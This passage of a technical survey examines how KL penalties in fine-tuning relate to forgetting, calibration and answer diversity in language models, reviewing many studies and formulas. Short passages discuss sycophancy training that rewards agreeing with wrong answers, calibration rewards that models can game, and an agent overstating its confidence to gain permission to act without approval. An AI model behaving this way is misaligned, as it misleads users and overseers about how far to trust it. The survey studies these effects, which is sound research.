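The researchers also computed the ideal labels for SFT. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the answers of the wrong parity and scaled up the rest to total 1. Training on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution moves the network no further from the original than the task requires. If low KL is the reason RL forgets less, SFT on these labels should do at least as well as RL, and it did forget less. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. Forgetting in this task therefore depended on which distribution the network learned,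 and hardly at all on whether it was trained with RL or SFT.

The forward KL, D(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. KL penalties restrict the reverse KL, D(π ‖ π_ref). The table compares how well different measures of change predicted forgetting in ParityMNIST.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| KL, the direction that training penalizes | 0.93 |
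| Total variation (the largest change in any event's probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, best of two measures | 0.55 |

The direction of the KL divergence made little difference here, but the paper doesn't compare the two directions for language models. Forward KL is also an odd target, because it becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to wrong answers that the reference sometimes gives. The measured values are finite only because a network never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero.

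Another reason the language-model result is weaker than the toy one is that its R² of 0.71 comes from pooling RL and SFT runs, which differ in both KL and forgetting. Some of the fit may therefore come from the difference between the two methods, and the relation may be weaker among runs of the same method. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they don't know why drift on a new task should damage old skills, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

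### Other explanations for RL's advantage

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They concluded that neither the KL penalty nor step-by-step reasoning was the main cause. In their account, the size of an RL update depends on how much the rewards vary, so the model hardly changes when all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward.

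Shenfeld and colleagues understood Lai and colleagues to be saying that RL forgets less because of negative examples, the wrong answers that it makes less likely. They tested this on chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO learns from the model's own right and wrong answers, and a simpler RL method learns only from its right ones. SFT learns from right answers written by another model, and SimPO learns from both right and wrong answers written by others. The two methods that used the model's own answers drifted less and forgot less than the other two, so negative examples weren't necessary to reduce forgetting.

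This result doesn't rule out the explanation based on reward variation. An update that shrinks when rewards stop varying would also tend to keep KL small, so Lai and colleagues may have described one way RL stays close to the reference policy.

Learning from the model's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting, however. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who include some of Lai's co-authors, studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the model trains on its own responses, but a teacher supplies the target probabilities for every token. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees extra information, such as a worked solution.

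One study trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on a mathematics competition benchmark compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, it had fallen to 34.4% on that benchmark and to 9.9% on tool use, where the original model scored 48.9%. After the third task, a version whose teacher kept changing fell to near zero on everything. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

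Wang and colleagues prove that a policy matching such a teacher generally has a larger KL than its success rate requires. The excess is the policy's divergence from the policy closest to the reference that has the same success rate. This extends the idea of avoidable drift to policies that are sometimes wrong. The theorem covers only KL, and they rely on *RL's Razor* for the link between KL and forgetting. They also found that SDPO changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did.

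They also found that the damage depends on how far an old task is from the new one. They measured this distance by comparing text embeddings of each benchmark and the training data. SDPO mostly improved scores on the nearest and farthest benchmarks, and the largest losses were at intermediate distances. For example, SDPO training on mathematics lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%. A single KL value for the new task can't show which old tasks are at these intermediate distances.

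### When the correlation breaks down

The relation between KL and the loss of earlier skills also looks much weaker when models learn facts from documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models either on 5,000 invented news stories that contradict the models' existing knowledge or on biomedical documents. For two of the models, they computed the correlation between KL per token on the training documents and the loss of two skills.

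| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six trained models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of these is, so the negative values don't show that more drift means less forgetting. Still, an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, and if the relation were that strong here, a sample of six would very rarely give a correlation as low as −0.55.

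One possible reason is that KL on these documents partly measures the intended learning. A model that learns more of the new facts will predict the text containing them differently, whether or not it loses earlier knowledge or skills.

Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning also had inconsistent effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories cut the mathematics score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 23.9%, but with a penalty of β = 0.1 the score fell only to 36.2%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it.

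Padmanabhan and colleagues' method, DiSC, gives a frozen copy of the model the beginning of a document, then trains the model to match the copy's predictions for a later sentence without being given the beginning itself. Llama answered 44.9% of questions about the news stories correctly after DiSC, compared with 35.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its instruction-following score fell by 6 points instead of 17. DiSC minimizes a forward KL, but the target is the model with the new information in its context, so training can move the model towards new facts while keeping its own way of writing.

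Fine-tuning mainly damaged the skills that post-training had added, namely following instructions, mathematics and coding. Across tasks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.56 to 0.98 in the four models. These figures are somewhat inflated because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained model's score. But the pattern also appears in skills that post-training had weakened. Qwen3-8B's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 56.5% to 47.4% in post-training, and fine-tuning on the news stories raised it to 53.9%. Drift away from the post-trained model was therefore partly a return to the pretrained one.

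### KL on the old tasks' prompts

The experiments above measured KL on the new task, which is convenient because developers already have its prompts. A guarantee against forgetting needs the old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derived such a guarantee from Pinsker's inequality. Let B be the range of possible rewards on an old task, and let K_old be the forward KL over whole responses to that task's prompts, measured from the policy as it was when it finished learning the task. Then

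change in average reward ≤ B · √(K_old / 2).

Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of KL, so the important difference from an ordinary penalty is which prompts the KL is measured on. A policy can have a KL of zero on every new-task prompt and still give completely different answers to old ones. The bound also becomes uninformative once the KL reaches 2 nats, which is only 0.002 nats per token for a 1,000-token answer.

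Luo and colleagues then challenged the idea that RL is naturally resistant to forgetting. They argue that earlier tests often used old datasets that models may have seen in pretraining, which would make the skills easier to keep. Their test uses five recent visual reasoning tasks, learned one after another: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

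| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| CPO, their method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

RL caused substantial forgetting, though less than SFT. A KL penalty on the current task reduced forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 in this model, and from 11.6 to 6.5 in a 2-billion-parameter one, at least in part by reducing learning. In the smaller model, the penalized policy averaged 48.8% just after each task, compared with 55.9% without the penalty, and it finished 2 points lower. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, which understates how much it reduced forgetting.

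CPO needs no data from old tasks. It finds the weights that changed most during training on earlier tasks and discourages further changes to them. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size had almost no benefit. KL on the old tasks' prompts also stayed much lower with CPO than with GSPO, which is consistent with the bound, although the experiment didn't vary that KL independently of other factors.

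### What the training target contains

A simple model shows why new-task data alone can erase an old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, considered a policy that gives probability w to an old behaviour and 1 − w to a new one, and reproduces both perfectly. If the two never overlap, training on examples of the new behaviour minimizes

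log( 1/(1 − w) ),

which is smallest at w = 0. The old behaviour disappears even though the policy had learned it perfectly, because giving it any probability makes the training examples less likely. If a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the optimum moves to w = λ. InstructGPT's pretraining mix works in a similar way, by putting the old text back into the training data.

One analysis models RL as minimizing the reverse KL divergence, D(π ‖ target). If the target gives the old behaviour a share α, the optimal policy gives it the same share. The analysis also includes a proof that, under this objective, learning the new behaviour barely disturbs the old one if the two are far apart. But the target contains the old behaviour by assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that real RL will preserve it.

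Training with a KL penalty targets the optimal policy π_opt, which depends on both the reference policy and the reward. At β = 0.1, each additional point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the penalty does little to preserve an old behaviour when the reward favours something else on the same prompts.

### More drift with less forgetting

The bound from Luo and colleagues limits how much a policy can lose at a given KL, but a policy with a large KL may lose nothing. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on science questions with SFT and then continued training it with RL. They defined KL on the prompts of old tasks, using the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. They found that the RL model had a larger KL from the original than the SFT model but kept more of its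 earlier skills.

They suggest that internal circuits explain retention better than KL does. A circuit here is a set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that together carry out a task. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of the 297 heads in the original model's circuit, and the SFT model's included about 52%.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from one small model, and the paper gives no KL values, so the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers also identified the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the surviving heads don't directly show that the circuits for older skills survived.

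### Style and facts

KL can be the same for a harmless change of style as for the loss of a fact. In the earlier greetings example, a model that used to open with any of 20 phrases, equally often, now always uses the same one. The KL is log 20, or 3.0 nats, and the user loses nothing of value. Suppose instead that a model names the right drug for a condition 95% of the time, and training makes it always name a wrong one. If its wrong answers keep their old proportions, the KL is log(1/0.05), which is also 3.0 nats.

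Averaging over prompts can hide the second change completely. If only one prompt in a hundred is about that drug, losing the fact adds 0.03 nats to the average, and it adds nothing if none of the new task's prompts mention the drug.

This helps explain why KL worked so well in ParityMNIST, where all the runs learned the same task from the same starting network and there was only one old skill to lose. When language model runs also share a starting model and a new task, KL on that task's prompts is a reasonable early warning that one run may have forgotten more than another. The results on news and biomedical text don't support applying a threshold from one task to another. To find out whether a model has kept a particular skill, developers need to measure KL on prompts that use it, and also test the answers to see whether the change affected the wording or the knowledge.

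## Calibration

A model's confidence can become a less reliable indicator of which answers are right, even if the model loses no knowledge. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Its confidence may be the probability it assigns to an answer, the share of repeated samples that agree on that answer, or a number it states.

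The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort N answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 45 of the first group right and 24 of the second, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

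A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores aren't useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore often add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

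OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew attention to the effect of post-training on calibration. On part of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. OpenAI withheld details of the training method, so outsiders can't tell how much KL divergence accompanied this change. Few developers have published such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

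### Overconfidence takes very little KL

Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions of similar difficulty. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Training then raises the probability to 99% without changing which answer the model prefers. The KL is

0.99 · log(0.99/0.70) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.30) = 0.31 nats.

The preferred answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the ECE is now 0.29.

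By contrast, always opening with a word the model previously opened with 5% of the time takes 3.0 nats, as in the earlier greetings example, and leaves calibration unchanged. The harmless change uses about ten times as much KL as the harmful one. Even complete certainty would take only log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, so a KL budget of 1 nat wouldn't prevent it.

### Why rewards for right answers favour certainty

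In the two-choice example, suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Moving from 70% to 99% raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 58% to about 70%. The model gets better at the task, but its probabilities no longer tell a user how far to trust it.

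Pretraining has the opposite incentive. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. In the example, that penalty is lowest on average at q = 0.7. Consistent with this, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also went through DPO.

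A KL penalty pulls the probability back towards the reference with a force proportional to β. The reward's push towards certainty is constant, and the two balance when

log( q/(1 − q) ) = log(0.7/0.3) + 0.4/β.

Halving β doubles the shift in log odds. At β = 1 the optimal confidence is 78%, and at β = 0.1 it is 99.2%.

Training runs may stop before reaching this optimum, and even a very small penalty can slow them down. *ReToolSQL* (2026) used RL to train a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without a penalty. It fell to 0.20 when β started at 0.005 and dropped to zero after 80 steps. Falling entropy is only a warning sign, because a model that has learned the right answers should also become more certain.

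### Calibration during RL with verifiable rewards

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration while Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and expected calibration error fell on all five.

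Ma and colleagues conclude that overconfidence got worse because a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variant counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. By their formula, it can never exceed ECE, yet on one benchmark they report 0.505 for the variant and 0.370 for ECE. They probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, those answers became more overconfident on average, but there may have been fewer of them.

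When the model stated its confidence as a number, the same variant fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This loss of discrimination is clearer evidence of harm than the overconfidence figures.

### What happens when developers add a KL penalty

No published study appears to plot calibration error against measured KL. The closest evidence is in *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.04. *CARE-RFT* measured ECE on TruthfulQA, taking the most common of ten sampled answers as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. The table shows the GRPO results. A mathematics problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

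| Training | Mathematics, 3B model | ECE, 3B model | Mathematics, 7B model | ECE, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 0.102 | 49.8% | 0.089 |
| RL without a penalty | 61.0% | 0.210 | 72.4% | 0.145 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 51.0% | 0.125 | 60.2% | 0.095 |
| RL with a skew KL penalty | 60.0% | 0.132 | 69.9% | 0.086 |

The KL penalty prevented most of the rise in ECE, but it also halved the gain in mathematics. Two other RL algorithms gave similar results. This is good evidence that a penalty can protect calibration in practice, at least on questions unlike those used in training.

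Some of the calibration error that the KL penalty prevented may have come from forgetting rather than overconfidence. Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 48.9% to 35.0%. That drop could raise expected calibration error (ECE) by as much as 0.14 even if the model's confidence stayed the same, and the actual rise was 0.108. Li and colleagues also tried learning only from wrong answers, which made the model underconfident and raised ECE to 0.242. RL can therefore damage calibration without making a model more confident.

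The skew penalty compares the policy with a blend of 80% policy and 20% reference. No token can be more than 1.25 times as likely under the policy as under the blend, so its log ratio is at most 0.22, however far the policy moves from the reference. With this penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, and its ECE was only slightly higher than under the ordinary penalty. This suggests that which probabilities change matters more than how large the KL is, although Li and colleagues compared types of penalty and did not compare measured KL values.

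*Where to Look* (2026) compares two KL penalty strengths on a different kind of calibration, whether a model moving through a scene stops at the right time. The stopping error rate rose from 2.4% before RL to 10.9% after RL with the stronger penalty (β = 0.05) and 23.5% with the weaker one (β = 0.01). However, task success also fell in both runs, so training had gone wrong more generally.

### Rewarding agreement with false claims

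Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, seems likely to harm calibration. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and β = 0.1. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language.

After 750 training steps, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse described in the paper's title. It also doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and the training may have been too weak to overcome that tendency. The test also measured calibration using the probabilities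 of the answer options, whereas the bonus rewarded confident wording.

Sahoo then corrected each model's probabilities with a standard method fitted on 200 questions with known answers. On the remaining questions, the sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 and the original model's from 0.101 to 0.060. Sahoo also proposes a hard limit on ECE during RL, but hasn't tested it.

### Training for calibration

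Developers can also repair calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) observe that such training makes a model favour the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option even when that option is wrong.

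Researchers fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions with known answers. For models that needed a stronger correction, they repeatedly grouped the questions by confidence, measured the accuracy of each group and adjusted the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7%. The method doesn't use the original reference policy, so improving calibration doesn't require moving the model back towards that policy.

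A well-calibrated reference can still be useful. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a way to use a pretrained model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence without labelled answers. With Gemma-3-12B as the pretrained model, GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Better-calibrated pretrained models gave better results.

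Another approach makes calibration part of the RL reward. In a method called RLCR, the model states its confidence c and loses (c − 1)² from its reward if the answer is right, or c² if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, this penalty is lowest on average at c = 0.7. A model can therefore give its preferred answer every time while stating the correct 70% confidence.

Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO on the five mathematics benchmarks. RLCR had an ECE of 0.139 for stated confidence and an accuracy of 56.5%, while GRPO had an ECE of 0.372 and an accuracy of 57.4%. Their method, DCPO, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, so the confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%.

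The justification for this separation is a proof that raising an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when calculating how calibration error changes. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict arises only if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

DCPO's reward is also biased. It is highest when the stated confidence matches a target halfway between the accuracy of all the sampled responses and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 70% of responses are right, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. The reward depends on the absolute distance from the target, so a model that can't tell which of its responses are right does best by always stating 0.85.

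A calibration reward may lower ECE without helping users spot errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such a reward lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC. Before training, the models mostly stated a few high confidence values, and RL can reinforce only the values that the models sample.

Calibration is even harder to maintain when an agent's stated confidence determines what it may do. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) proves that a reward for acting without approval can make inflated confidence optimal, even alongside a penalty like RLCR's. Suppose an agent may act only if it states at least 80% confidence, and its true chance of success is 70%. Stating 80% instead of 70% adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to its average penalty, so the agent does best by overstating its confidence if permission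 to act is worth more than 0.01.

### How small the KL would have to be

If the reference is calibrated, a small enough KL protects calibration. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of K nats on the test questions can change average confidence by at most √(K/2). ECE can't rise by more than this as long as each answer keeps its accuracy and stays in the same confidence group. This bound guarantees a rise of at most 0.05 only if K is at most 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats. The targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used are more than 1,000 times larger.

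The values of β used in practice are also too small to guarantee calibration. In the two-choice example, β would have to be about 1.6 to keep the optimal confidence at or below 75%, and the accuracy of sampled answers would then rise by only 2 points. Li and colleagues used 0.04, and β started at 0.005 in *ReToolSQL*. If a model stays calibrated at such values, the guarantee can't be the reason. Training may have stopped early, or had little effect on the questions in the calibration test.

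The reference policy may itself be poorly calibrated. Before RL, the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.435. A strong KL penalty would have preserved most of that error, whereas RLCR and DCPO removed much of it by changing how the model stated its confidence.

Developers could make KL more informative by computing it only on the answer, which for a multiple-choice question requires only the probabilities of the options. A new opening word would then add nothing to the KL, while a rise in the model's confidence from 70% to 99% would still add 0.31 nats. But the KL would be the same if the model had learned enough to be right 99% of the time, and its calibration error would then be zero.

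## Diversity of answers

A model can lose variety in its answers while remaining just as accurate. If the reference policy gives ten good answers to a prompt with equal probability, and the trained model gives only one of them, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, even though accuracy hasn't changed. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the peaks of a probability distribution are called modes.

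The KL divergence produced by a collapse in diversity depends on how evenly the reference policy spread its answers. If it gave one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% each, dropping those nine produces a KL of only log(1/0.91), or 0.09 nats. An increase in diversity can also raise KL. In the earlier example of a blunt and a polite response, training moved a 90/10 split to an even one, which produced a KL of 0.51 nats.

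Writing out the definition of KL makes the relation exact:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y),

where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) · log π(y) is the policy's entropy. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over m answers and the policy gives no others, the last term is log m, and the KL is log m − H(π). Every nat of KL is then a nat of lost entropy. With any other reference, KL mixes the loss of variety with a preference for answers that the reference seldom gave.

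### Early evidence that a penalty helps

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) is a standard reference for the finding that RL from human feedback raises quality but reduces diversity. *SuperHF* (2023) compared two runs of a method that trains a model on its own highest-scoring responses. Without a KL penalty, the model produced nearly identical completions and earned the highest rewards. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.35, its completions stayed about as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower.

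*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar trade-off with RL. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made responses more diverse and lowered alignment performance.

Some researchers treat the KL penalty as a guarantee of diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference policy could give. The proof is correct, but that probability can be so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that no user will ever see the answer.

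### The ratio between two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out how small those probabilities get. They start from the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and compare two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

log( π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

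If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the optimal policy makes the better answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A reward model almost never gives two good essays exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one essay.

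If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the two answers keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. This is the usual case in RL with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model gives one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, even with a weaker penalty.

When one answer has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely under the trained policy. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 had a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, and an answer with a reward of 1 had −5.95. According to the formula, they are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy gave more probability to the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10.

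The paper's title fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. When correct answers receive equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, so any narrowness in that mix comes from the reference rather than the objective.

In practice, training often collapses onto a single answer. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula for the optimum predicts a mix of both answers unless the original model hardly ever said 2, so something other than the optimum must have caused much of this collapse.

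### How training narrows answers that score the same

A feedback loop probably causes this loss of diversity. RL reinforces only the answers it samples, so a correct answer that starts slightly ahead comes up more often, gets more reinforcement and pulls further ahead. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) prove for an idealized model that the training dynamics produce this concentration and that binary rewards don't favour it by themselves. As an answer becomes rare, it is seldom sampled and its expected contribution to the update approaches zero, so the collapse is hard to reverse.

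A KL penalty opposes this loop by lowering the net reward for an answer that has grown too common. Its strength is proportional to β, and at β = 0.001 it is weak compared with the reinforcement from rewards of 0 and 1. A run can therefore lose an answer long before the penalty restores the balance. The resulting policy can then differ from the optimum, where training would eventually settle.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward, and find that KL only resists that pressure. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's own probability of that outcome. A rare success then receives a larger reward than a common one, and the resulting policy gives outcomes probabilities in proportion to their original rewards. A KL penalty is no longer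 needed to prevent collapse, and β only sets how far the policy moves from the reference towards those proportions.

### Why forward KL doesn't automatically cover every answer

Many researchers expect the forward KL, D(π_ref ‖ π), to preserve variety better than the usual direction. Textbooks describe the usual KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mass-covering". The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the usual KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both.

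GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the bell curve being unable to match the target. A flexible policy can match both peaks, and both divergences reach their minimum of zero when it matches the target exactly. A language model is much closer to the flexible case.

Replacing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, training maximizes

E_π(r) − β · D(π_ref ‖ π).

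Only the terms Σ π · r and β · Σ π_ref · log π depend on the policy. Setting the derivative for each answer equal to a constant Λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives r + β · π_ref/π = Λ. The optimum is therefore

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

with Λ larger than the highest reward. Two answers with the same reward have the same denominator, so they again keep the ratio they had under the reference. Forward KL does nothing extra for the rarer of two correct answers.

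The direction of the KL penalty still matters when rewards differ. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. Under the usual penalty, the weaker answer has a probability of 0.005%. Under the forward penalty, solving for Λ gives it 4.8%. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forward penalty leaves every answer at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or about 1% here. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL doesn't ensure an even spread, but it concentrates probability much less than the usual penalty does.

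### Adjusting the reward instead

If the objective has the wrong optimum, developers can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference finds most likely. Every answer that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

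and the others keep their original reward. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so each good answer ends up with the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). The adjustment can be tiny. If the reference gives one correct answer 1% of the time and another 0.1%, then at β = 0.01 the rarer one earns 1.023 instead of 1.

In the task where the model answers 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often without becoming less correct. This worked with both forward and reverse KL, while ordinary training collapsed to one number.

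The results for chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a reward model and sorted its responses to each test prompt into functionally distinct kinds. The original model averaged 4.0 kinds per prompt, and ordinary RL averaged 3.9. MARA averaged 4.1 with the usual KL and 4.6 with the forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA also scored higher on a second reward model, but by one measure its responses were no more varied in meaning than those from ordinary RL. On one drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules at the looser of two thresholds, about 4% more than the 6,569 found by an established method.

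A limitation of MARA's formula is that it equalizes the probabilities of whole responses, so a solution with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of a solution with only one. It also gives full weight to any response that a flawed reward model places above the threshold, however unlikely that response is under the reference policy.

MARA is hard to reconcile with treating KL as a measure of alignment cost. Evening out a 90/10 split between two correct answers makes the policy more diverse, but it also increases the KL from the reference policy.

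### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about forward KL. They blame the usual KL for the loss of diversity in RL with verifiable rewards and report that forward KL largely prevents it.

Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the original model. Prompts that it answers correctly at least six times out of eight for Llama, or seven for Qwen, form a mastered set. The rest form an exploration set. On exploration prompts, the model trains on the reward with no KL penalty. On mastered prompts, it trains only on a forward KL, estimated from a stored correct response by the original model. They also test the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with an equal blend of the two.

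In one test, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote database queries in five recognizable styles, trained it, and then sampled 32 responses to each question. Most of the responses were in one style after training with the usual KL penalty, but the model kept using several styles after training with forward KL.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on a database benchmark called Bird. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem, and Spider is a second database benchmark that the training didn't use.

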